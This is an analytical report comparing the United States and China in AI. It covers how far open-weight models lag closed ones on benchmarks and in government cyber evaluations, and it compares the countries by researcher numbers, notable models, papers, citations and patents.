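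*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates lags from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, or about three months, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

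So it matters which lag someone is quoting. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If that happened at the end of July, as Moonshot had planned, and no other open model overtook K3, the lag would have grown to about 190 days by early November. It would then have dropped to 64 days in a single day, so both "six months" and "two months" would have been accurate that week.

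An average over time avoids this problem. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They find an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch's October 2025 estimate. However, the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (158.2, April 2026). The scores probably share some errors, so the lag is less uncertain than this overlap suggests, but a one-month difference between two estimates still means little.

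A lag in months can also be converted back into a difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a person would need. Open models were about 4.4 months behind closed models, whose task length was doubling every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long. The task length of open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

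Forecasts that extend a trend on a single index deserve suspicion. In June 2026, Dborin did this in *Prediction* and forecast that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. The average over 18 separate tests would have been a better guide, since it had stayed near five months.

### Why open models are not a measure of China

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Analysts often treat the result as the gap between China and the United States, since the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American, but Chinese companies also make closed models. On Arena in March 2026, ByteDance's closed model was 10 points ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5, the best open one. The gap between the countries was therefore 39 points, rather than the 49 between open and closed models.

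American companies also release open models. By Raschka's measure, the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Judging the United States by its open models would therefore put it three months behind China.

The choice of release date also affects the comparison. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported the launch on 27 October, eight days before the weights came out. A comparison of countries should use the launch date, which reduces Kimi's lag at release from 64 days to 56 or less.

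As long as the best open model is Chinese and the best closed one is American, the lag between them is an upper limit on China's lag on the same test, because China's best model of any kind must be at least as good as its best open one. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals stopped publishing weights, the open models' lag would jump without China becoming any less capable.

### What government evaluations found

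The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI 2026). On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, it looked about as good as American models that were two months old. yaroslavvb's count, based on a public index, similarly gives a gap of 2.2 months.

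CAISI's method comes from exam research. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The five subject areas have equal weight, and CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

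| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
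| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

DeepSeek did far worse on the two tests whose questions are not public, as we would expect if developers train their models towards public tests. But the widest gap is on hacking challenges that CAISI took from a university's teaching platform, so private questions can't be the whole explanation. The three tests with large gaps are also hard, while competition mathematics has become too easy to separate the models, with even the small GPT-5.4 mini scoring at least 90 per cent. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and reports a similar result, with a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

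On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, so its odds were about 12 times as high, and it would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time. Arena's points are almost the same size, with 200 points multiplying the odds of winning a vote by 3.2. CAISI put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 199 points, but on Arena it had led ByteDance's model by only 39. The comparison is rough because the two leads are over different Chinese models, but users' votes seem to show much less of the gap than hard tasks do.

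CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, so it helps that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run similar tests of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models during most of 2025.

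The lag depended on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also built a simulated company network and tested models on a 32-step attack against it, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

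Kimi K3 had the largest reported shortfall. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, the British and American governments released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

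In October, Barry estimated for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3, then the best open model for hacking, was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds it comparable to an Anthropic model from June, about four months before Kimi's launch.

Hacking tests may exaggerate how far China lags in AI overall, because developers can choose to limit their models' hacking ability. China Daily reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the new Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

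| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open models, general index, average | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
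| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 months |

The best Chinese models appear to be three to four months behind on general public tests and perhaps four to eight months behind on hard or private ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts open models always 6 to 18 months behind, but that is an overall judgement about their history. The lag has probably been shorter in 2026.

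### Training for the test and learning from rivals

Developers everywhere have reasons to train their models for well-known tests. A model's training data may include the test questions or very similar ones. Stanford HAI describes criticism of Meta for using special versions of Llama 4 to climb the rankings and possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed. A high Arena rating may also partly reflect training for the test, since research cited in the same report found that extra data from Arena-style conversations improves results on tests based on Arena.

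The effect on national comparisons depends on which country's developers do this more. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, thinks that Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmark scores than closed American laboratories do. According to *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026* (bayesiansapien, 2026), a summary of Lambert's views, distillation helps them do so.

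Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The new model can gain real ability without all the experiments that the stronger model's developer had to pay for. Its benchmark scores may also overstate its ability, because it imitates the stronger model best on the kinds of question that its developer collected. Lambert thinks the remaining advantage of closed models is their robustness and usefulness in unfamiliar situations, which benchmarks measure poorly.

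Distillation can help a laboratory follow a rival closely but not take the lead, because the laboratory can't learn from a model that doesn't exist yet. If American companies prevented distillation, Chinese laboratories that rely on it would fall further behind even with the same staff and chips. A three-month lag is therefore good evidence of what Chinese companies can offer now, but weaker evidence of how fast they could advance without learning from rivals' models.

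### Unreleased models and thinking time

Public comparisons begin when a company releases a model, but the company may have used it internally for months. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag between what the laboratories actually have is:

true lag = measured lag + American release delay − Chinese release delay

If American laboratories held models back for three months before release and Chinese laboratories did so for one month, a Chinese lag of three months measured by release dates would really be five months. The lag is hard to correct because the delays vary and companies seldom publish them. The correction matters most if laboratories use their unreleased models to develop the next ones.

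Scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses to answer. A model that reasons for longer or makes several attempts usually solves more problems, so a comparison can favour whichever model had the larger allowance. CAISI set the same limits for every model, such as 1 million tokens (pieces of text), adjusted for token type, for a PortBench task. It notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of such limits.

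The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts with different models. In AISI's network simulation, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. More attempts don't always help, though. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of the attack and then got stuck. It is fairest to compare models at equal token counts when asking which works better with the same allowance, and at equal spending when asking which gives a customer more for the money.

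### How easy tests hide a gap

When most models can answer most of a test's questions, the test no longer separates them. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo, which were 1 percentage point apart on the general knowledge test MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. MMLU-Pro has since become easy too, and the top 15 models are within about 4 points of one another. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scores 87.8 per cent on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 87.4 per cent. On Epoch's broader index, however, Qwen3.5 is 7.6 points behind GPT-5.2. Epoch equates an 8-point gap with an average lag of four months.

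Arena has a similar problem. Many users ask questions that every leading model can answer, then vote for the answer whose length or style they prefer. Stanford HAI warns that these preferences may not match accuracy. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind the top American model on Arena, which is the basis for the claim that it "briefly matched" the United States. By Raschka's measure, however, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

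Easy tests are still useful for some purposes. A company that wants a model to summarise emails may find that the best Chinese and American ones do it equally well. But for comparisons about national security or scientific research, the hardest tasks matter most, so the larger estimates of the lag are the better guide.

### Counting notable models

Another approach is to count the important models that each country produces. Stanford HAI reports 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models that advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or attracted many citations. The selection depends on their judgement and does not cover every model.

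A count gives each listed model the same weight, so a country's total rises when its companies release many versions. OpenAI had 19 models on the list and Alibaba had 11, each more than a third of its country's total. Anthropic, whose model led Arena in March 2026, had seven, and DeepSeek had four. Counts are therefore a better guide to the breadth of a country's AI industry than to the quality of its best model.

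Model counts are also unreliable for measuring growth. The Next Web writes that China's count doubled from 15 to 30 in a year, but Stanford HAI reports that the number of new models fell in every major region. The two statements probably use different editions of the data. Epoch keeps adding older models to its list, so a 2024 count made in 2025 is likely to be too low. If the number of Chinese models fell to 30 in 2025, the revised figure for 2024 must be above 30, more than double the original 15.

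### South Korea and the United Kingdom

Smaller countries show how loosely model counts follow private investment. In 2025, South Korean AI companies raised $1.78 billion and British ones raised $5.9 billion, according to Stanford HAI. Yet South Korea produced five notable models and the United Kingdom only one.

LG AI Research, the laboratory of the electronics group LG, made four of the five Korean models. LG presumably funds the laboratory from its own revenue, and private investment figures leave out such spending. In the United Kingdom, 172 AI companies received their first recorded funding in 2025, compared with 59 in South Korea, but few of these companies train their own large models.

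The British count is also low because of how Google DeepMind's models are credited. Stanford HAI says it credits a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution based there, which seems to include DeepMind's London staff. But Epoch AI's data list DeepMind as an American organisation, and Stanford HAI's tally of organisations includes DeepMind's work under Google, which had 12 notable models. If the United Kingdom received credit for five of those, it would have six and overtake South Korea.

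The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter. If each of the six models had been equally likely to come from either country, a split of five to one or wider would happen 22 per cent of the time. The comparison is good evidence that more private investment does not guarantee more notable models, but weak evidence that South Korea is ahead of the United Kingdom in AI.

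## Comparing countries by where AI researchers train and work

By the most common measure, more of the world's leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. That measure counts only people who publish at one academic conference, so it misses many of the engineers who train frontier models. It is a better guide to where a country's future researchers will come from than to how strong its laboratories are today.

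### How analysts count researchers

The best-known studies use papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large and selective machine learning conference. Analysts trace where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and now works. They use the country of the first degree as a proxy for nationality, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston counts as American.

Counting conference authors works well for academics but misses people who don't publish, such as the engineers who keep thousands of chips running together. It also misses researchers whose employers keep their work secret. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or size of several of their largest models, and people who work on secret models have less to submit to a conference. Conference counts therefore probably understate the American AI workforce.

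Profiles on professional networks such as LinkedIn cover engineers who never publish. But users choose their own job titles, and LinkedIn closed its Chinese service in 2023, so its profiles are a poor basis for comparing the two countries.

Staff lists, such as the authors named on a laboratory's papers, come closest to identifying the people who build a particular model. But they leave out anyone the company chooses not to name and include people who aren't researchers. Of the 197 contributors to DeepSeek's V3 paper, 148 worked purely on research and engineering, and most of the others labelled data or worked in business and compliance.

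Counts of a country's AI researchers depend heavily on how "researcher" is defined. Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people from outputs such as papers and new models, and reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States. Digital Science, a research data company, counts 14,000 active AI researchers there and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Zeki does not cover China, and an analyst who compared its American figure with Digital Science's Chinese one would find a US lead of more than 4 to 1, while Digital Science's own figures give China a lead of 3.6 to 1.

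### From an American lead to a Chinese one

MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's research group, published the first NeurIPS talent tracker. MacroPolo (2020) sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference and found that American institutions employed nearly 60 per cent of them, about six times China's share. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the analysis for 2022 and found that the share of researchers working outside their home country had fallen by 13 percentage points, to 42 per cent.

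The newest tracker is the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026). It traced the full careers of 10,280 of the 25,677 NeurIPS 2025 authors. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) explains that the career histories came from OpenReview, the conference's submissions website, where researchers enter their own details.

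| NeurIPS conference | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Researchers with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Researchers working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Researchers working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2022 column uses Carnegie's figures. MacroPolo had put the American share that year at 42 per cent. Using that figure would reduce the later fall in the American share from 12 percentage points to 8, but China would still overtake the United States.

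The Economist analysed the same conference and got similar results. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports The Economist's findings that half of the 2025 researchers began their careers in China and that nearly 70 per cent of Chinese graduates stayed there. This agreement makes counting errors less likely, but NeurIPS authors may still be the wrong people to count.

China's lead was also measured only among the 40 per cent of authors the Carnegie study could trace. China was 6.4 percentage points ahead in that group, based on the exact shares in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. If the United States were a little over 4 points ahead among the other 60 per cent, the two countries would be level overall.

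The number of leading researchers working in the United States may have risen even though the American share fell, because the conference accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the American group grew by about 60 per cent while the Chinese group more than tripled. With so many more papers accepted, having a paper at the conference may also be a looser definition of "elite".

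Almost all of the leading researchers in China took their first degree there:

57% with Chinese first degrees × 69% who stayed ≈ 39% of all researchers traced

China employs 41 per cent of leading AI researchers, so at most about one in twenty of those it employs took a first degree abroad. Researchers with American first degrees make up 13 per cent of the total, and 89 per cent of them work in the United States. That is about 12 per cent of all leading researchers, but only a third of those working in the United States. The United States therefore depends on immigration for its position, while China depends on its own universities.

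Google was the largest employer of these researchers in 2022. By 2025, the two largest were Peking University and Tsinghua University. Both universities have clearly grown, but Google may also be publishing less, and a count of authors can't separate the two effects.

### Who stays in the United States and who returns

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 researchers. Of these, 100 had first degrees from China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

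The ten who went to China were unusually influential, so the return rate of 10 per cent makes their return look less important than it was. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot, makes the Kimi models.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used the research database OpenAlex to examine the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at American ones, most for one year, and only 15 of the 201 still had an American affiliation. Zegart and Johnston conclude that researchers who train in the United States "are not retained."

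Data on DeepSeek's staff can't show how many Chinese AI researchers return from abroad. Zegart and Johnston started with people who work for a Chinese company, so they were bound to find that most of those who had gone abroad came back. Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or Stanford don't appear on DeepSeek's papers. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people already in the United States, which is the right group for measuring how many leave. But their sample is small and includes only researchers who had arrived by 2019, so it is weak evidence about more recent students.

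The DeepSeek study is better evidence that China can train frontier researchers at home. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution extends it to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as in the original study. The 80 with American experience were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

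The details of individual careers are less reliable. The 2025 study's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, a children's hospital and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers, so OpenAlex has probably confused some of DeepSeek's staff with other people of the same name. Such errors add foreign experience that the staff never had, so the true home-trained share may be higher. OpenAlex can also err in the other direction, by missing a degree abroad that led to no publications.

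The team of 31 people who worked on every paper shows how unstable the records are. In 2025, 14 of them appeared to have worked only in China, but the number fell to ten in the update. The 31 must be the same people, because anyone who worked on all seven papers also worked on the first five. Either several of them gained foreign affiliations within a year or the database changed their histories.

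### Falling arrivals and a growing stock

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in the last year. For every 100 who arrived in 2017, about 55 arrived in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so about half of the total fall came in the last year. A recent move may not show up in the data until the researcher publishes from a new address, so later editions could revise the 2025 figure.

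This is a fall in a flow, and the stock of researchers can keep growing while it happens. Each year the stock changes as follows:

new stock = old stock + newly trained residents + arrivals − people who leave or retire

Suppose a country has 100,000 researchers, trains 6,000 a year, attracts 3,000 from abroad and loses 4,000. Arrivals then fall by 89 per cent, to 330 a year, and nothing else changes.

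| | Arrivals stay at 3,000 | Arrivals fall to 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first year | 5,000 | 2,330 |
| Stock after one year | 105,000 | 102,330 |
| Stock after ten years | 150,000 | 123,300 |

After one year, the stock of researchers is less than 3 per cent smaller than it would have been, a difference too small to notice in most statistics. After ten years, it is 18 per cent smaller. The damage is greater if the researchers who did not come would have been better than average.

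America's actual flows appear even smaller relative to its stock. Stanford HAI's only chart of movement shows net flow (arrivals minus departures). The American figure fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These seem to be monthly averages, which would make the net gain about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025. Even the peak was under 2 per cent of Zeki's 220,520. If Stanford HAI's 89 per cent fall is also based on net flow, an increase in departures could explain part of it.

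Lynch writes that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "of any country by far". In Zeki's data, it has more than four times as many as India, which ranks second, but those data can't be used to compare the United States with China.

### Visas, travel and pay

Chinese researchers have faced more obstacles in the United States since 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas, searches of phones and laptops at the border, and espionage prosecutions that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of Chinese university researchers in the United States, 42 per cent felt that the government had racially profiled them.

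In 2026 the American government proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers. OpenAI could easily pay that, but a university or a small start-up might not be able to. The United States may also be training fewer future researchers. *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports that international enrolment in science and engineering fell by 9 per cent between 2024 and 2025, mainly because 24 per cent fewer master's students came from India. This decline hurts the United States but does not necessarily help China.

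China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports little success. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way.

China has done better at keeping its own graduates. Ma told The News International (*China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026) that China had built a "formidable" AI industry, with companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to stop them leaving, though there are no good data comparing total pay with American offers. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of researchers moving back to China. The trackers suggest that returns matter less than decisions not to leave, since most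 established researchers in the United States stayed there.

Restrictions may affect junior people most. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com summary of a longer article, quotes a researcher named Li who expects elite scientists and founders to keep moving between countries while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. Li worries most about losing "the tacit layer", the practical knowledge that people carry with them and rarely write down. Conference data would miss much of this change because many of those engineers don't publish.

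### Whether researcher numbers predict capability

Talent may be a leading indicator of AI capability because researchers take years to train. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. Graduates of that year who went on to a doctorate are only now starting their careers. According to City AM, nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. China's share of leading researchers will therefore probably keep rising for some years, whatever either government does now.

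China's progress since 2019 fits this argument. That year, 29 per cent of NeurIPS authors came from China but only 11 per cent worked there, and Chinese laboratories later came within months of the leading American ones. But Chinese companies also gained money, chips and American models to learn from in those years, so this progress alone doesn't show how much the researchers contributed.

Sceptics reply that building a frontier model takes a few hundred very good people, not tens of thousands. OpenAI named 265 authors on the safety report for its o1 model, and DeepSeek's core team has 31. One per cent of NeurIPS 2025 authors is 257 people. By that standard, many countries have enough researchers for a frontier laboratory, so a shortage of researchers can't explain why so few have one.

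Those few hundred people also do not necessarily work in the country where they trained. According to a leaked list cited by 凤凰网, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. 凤凰网 also cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15 per cent of GPT-5's contributors had a Chinese degree. China's universities therefore strengthen American laboratories too, but a comparison by first degree would credit all of that contribution to China.

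Researchers in the United States also have far more computing power. The country has about nine times China's compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, and fewer leading researchers, according to the Carnegie study. That works out to roughly ten times as much compute per leading researcher as in China. The figure is only illustrative, because companies use many of the chips to serve customers and many conference authors work at universities. But it helps explain how China can have more researchers and still be behind. Even Moonshot, whose founder is one of the most successful returnees, warned that losing overseas compute could double the time between its major models.

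Compute is therefore the better guide to the next year or two, and talent matters more over a decade. The longer forecast depends on people still doing most of the research. A student who starts university in 2026 will probably finish a doctorate around 2035. If AI systems can do much of the work by then, a country could expand its research capacity by adding chips.

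## Comparing countries by papers, citations and patents

The United States led China by 23 to 1 in private AI investment in 2025, but Chinese institutions publish more AI papers and receive more citations than those of any other country. China's patent office also grants most of the world's AI patents. An analyst who used only papers, citations and patents would expect the best models to be Chinese, so these measures mislead in the opposite direction from investment.

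Reports disagree on the size of China's lead because they draw on different editions of the same index. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers 2023, and its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 2024.

| | 2023 (2025 edition) | 2024 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of AI papers | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| American share of AI papers | 9.2% | 7.3% |
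| AI papers with no known country | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| China's share of citations | 22.6% | 20.6% |
| American share of citations | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| China's share of AI patents granted | 69.7% | 74.2% |

China's share of papers seems to have fallen by more than five percentage points in a year. But the share of papers with no known country almost doubled, which Stanford HAI thinks reflects a change in the underlying records. Leaving those papers out removes the fall:

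2023: 23.20 ÷ (100 − 20.65) = 29.2%

2024: 17.76 ÷ (100 − 39.25) = 29.2%

The American share rises on this basis from 11.6 to 12.0 per cent. The calculation assumes that papers with no known country are split among countries in the same proportions as the rest.

Other yearly changes in these data are also suspect. Government institutions' reported share of Chinese AI papers rose from 7 per cent in one edition to 25 per cent in the next. In *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, the newsletter China Innovation Watch attributes the higher figure to the state's role in Chinese research, but that role is unlikely to have more than tripled in a year.

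### How a paper counts as AI, and for which country

Stanford HAI starts with the computer science publications in OpenAlex, which holds more than 260 million publications in total. A program called the CSO Classifier then searches each title and abstract for direct mentions of about 2,400 AI topics, compares word meanings to find related ideas, and removes topics that don't fit with the others.

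The category of AI papers is broad. It contained about 258,000 papers in 2024, or 41 per cent of all computer science papers, and only 13 per cent of them concerned generative AI. A paper on recognising number plates counts as much as one on training language models. AI research outside computer science, such as in the social sciences, may be missing.

The index covers only English-language papers. CSET's separate count misses papers without an English title or abstract, as well as many Chinese journals, according to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026). Both counts therefore probably understate how much Chinese researchers publish.

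A paper's country depends on where its authors work, not on their nationality, so a paper by a Chinese student at Stanford counts as American. When authors work in different countries, their countries' credit depends on the counting method. If two authors are in Beijing and one is in Boston, whole counting, which both Stanford HAI and CSET use, gives China and the United States one paper each. Fractional counting gives China two thirds of a paper and the United States one third.

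The choice can change a national comparison a lot. Suppose six of a field's ten papers have only Chinese authors, one has only American authors, and three are like the Beijing and Boston paper.

| Method | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting, as a share of the 10 papers | 90% | 40% | 2.25 to 1 |
| Whole counting, as a share of the 13 credits | 69% | 31% | 2.25 to 1 |
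| Fractional counting | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |

Whole counting favours the country that writes a larger share of its papers with foreign co-authors, in this example the United States. Stanford HAI's national shares add up to 100 per cent, so they must be shares of credits, although the report calls them shares of publications.

The long-term trend does not depend on the method. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses fractional counting and finds that the combined share of the United States and the European Union has fallen from over 57 per cent. In Stanford HAI's whole counts for 2024, the United States and all of Europe together had about 30 per cent of the credits with a known country.

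### From all papers to the most cited

China's lead shrinks when citations replace papers, and it disappears among the most cited work.

| Measure | China | United States | China to United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Responsible AI papers at leading conferences, 2024 | 322 | 788 | 0.4 to 1 |
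| Responsible AI papers at leading conferences, 2025 | 812 | 394 | 2.1 to 1 |

The American count in the top 100 fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024. China's stayed at 33 or 34 until 2023 and then rose to 41. The 2024 list may still change, because its papers have had little time to attract citations. Stanford HAI assigns organisations to the country of their headquarters in the top 100 but not in the total, so a paper from an American company's Beijing laboratory could count as Chinese in the total and American in the top 100.

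The conference figures, which CIW takes from the same index, cover only "responsible AI", such as work on fairness, privacy and safety. CIW sees the 2025 reversal as a structural shift in research, but the American count halved in a single year, which suggests that the method or coverage also changed. The Carnegie study of NeurIPS authors is better evidence of a modest Chinese lead at the top conferences.

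### Citations from a country's own researchers

Researchers everywhere tend to cite work from their own country, which inflates the citation counts of countries with many researchers. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured this home bias using 3.75 million articles from 461 leading journals in all sciences, published between 2000 and 2021. If nationality made no difference, a country that writes 15 per cent of the world's papers would supply about 15 per cent of the citations to any country's work, including its own. Home bias is the excess:

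home bias = share of citations that come from home − share of the world's papers

China: 57.2 − 14.9 = 42.3 percentage points

United States: 37.1 − 21.2 = 15.9 percentage points

After correcting for home bias, Qiu and colleagues move China from second place in citations to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Their 14.9 per cent benchmark may be too low for China because it is an average over two decades, while most Chinese articles are recent and draw their citations from years when China published much more. Using China's 25.8 per cent share of leading journal articles in 2021 instead would reduce its home bias to 31 points, still about twice the American figure.

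*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026), by contrast, finds that China's home bias is modest, falling, and no stronger than that of other major producers. It compares real citations with a randomly reshuffled network that keeps each country's publication volume the same. It also credits each paper to the first author's country, whereas Qiu and colleagues divide credit among all the countries listed. The size of China's home bias is therefore unsettled, and neither study is limited to AI.

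Counting only foreign citations would not give a neutral measure either. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that other countries cite American work more than expected and Chinese work less, though the preference against Chinese work has weakened. Foreign researchers may find Chinese papers less useful, or they may overlook good ones.

A rough calculation shows how much home citations could matter in AI. If the home shares that Qiu and colleagues found also apply to AI papers, citations from abroad make up:

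China: 20.6% × (1 − 0.572) = 8.8% of the world total

United States: 12.6% × (1 − 0.371) = 7.9% of the world total

Excluding citations from within the same country shrinks China's lead in citations from a ratio of 1.6 to about 1.1. China still leads slightly, even though this correction is extreme in treating every home citation as worthless.

### What patent counts measure

China's lead is largest in patents. It accounted for 74.2 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024, compared with 12.1 per cent for the United States. Stanford HAI assigns each invention to the country whose patent office granted it first, regardless of where the inventors live. If an American company applies in both countries and the Chinese office grants its patent first, the patent counts as Chinese. The figure therefore reflects where companies want protection as well as where they do research.

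Analysts also struggle to decide which patents are about AI. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Patents in the United States and China* that only 40.5 per cent of the patents flagged by the US patent office's classifier were about AI, and that the classifier found only 37.5 per cent of the real AI patents. At those rates, if there were 1,000 real AI patents, the classifier would flag about 926 patents, which is close to the correct total, but only about 375 of them would be about AI.

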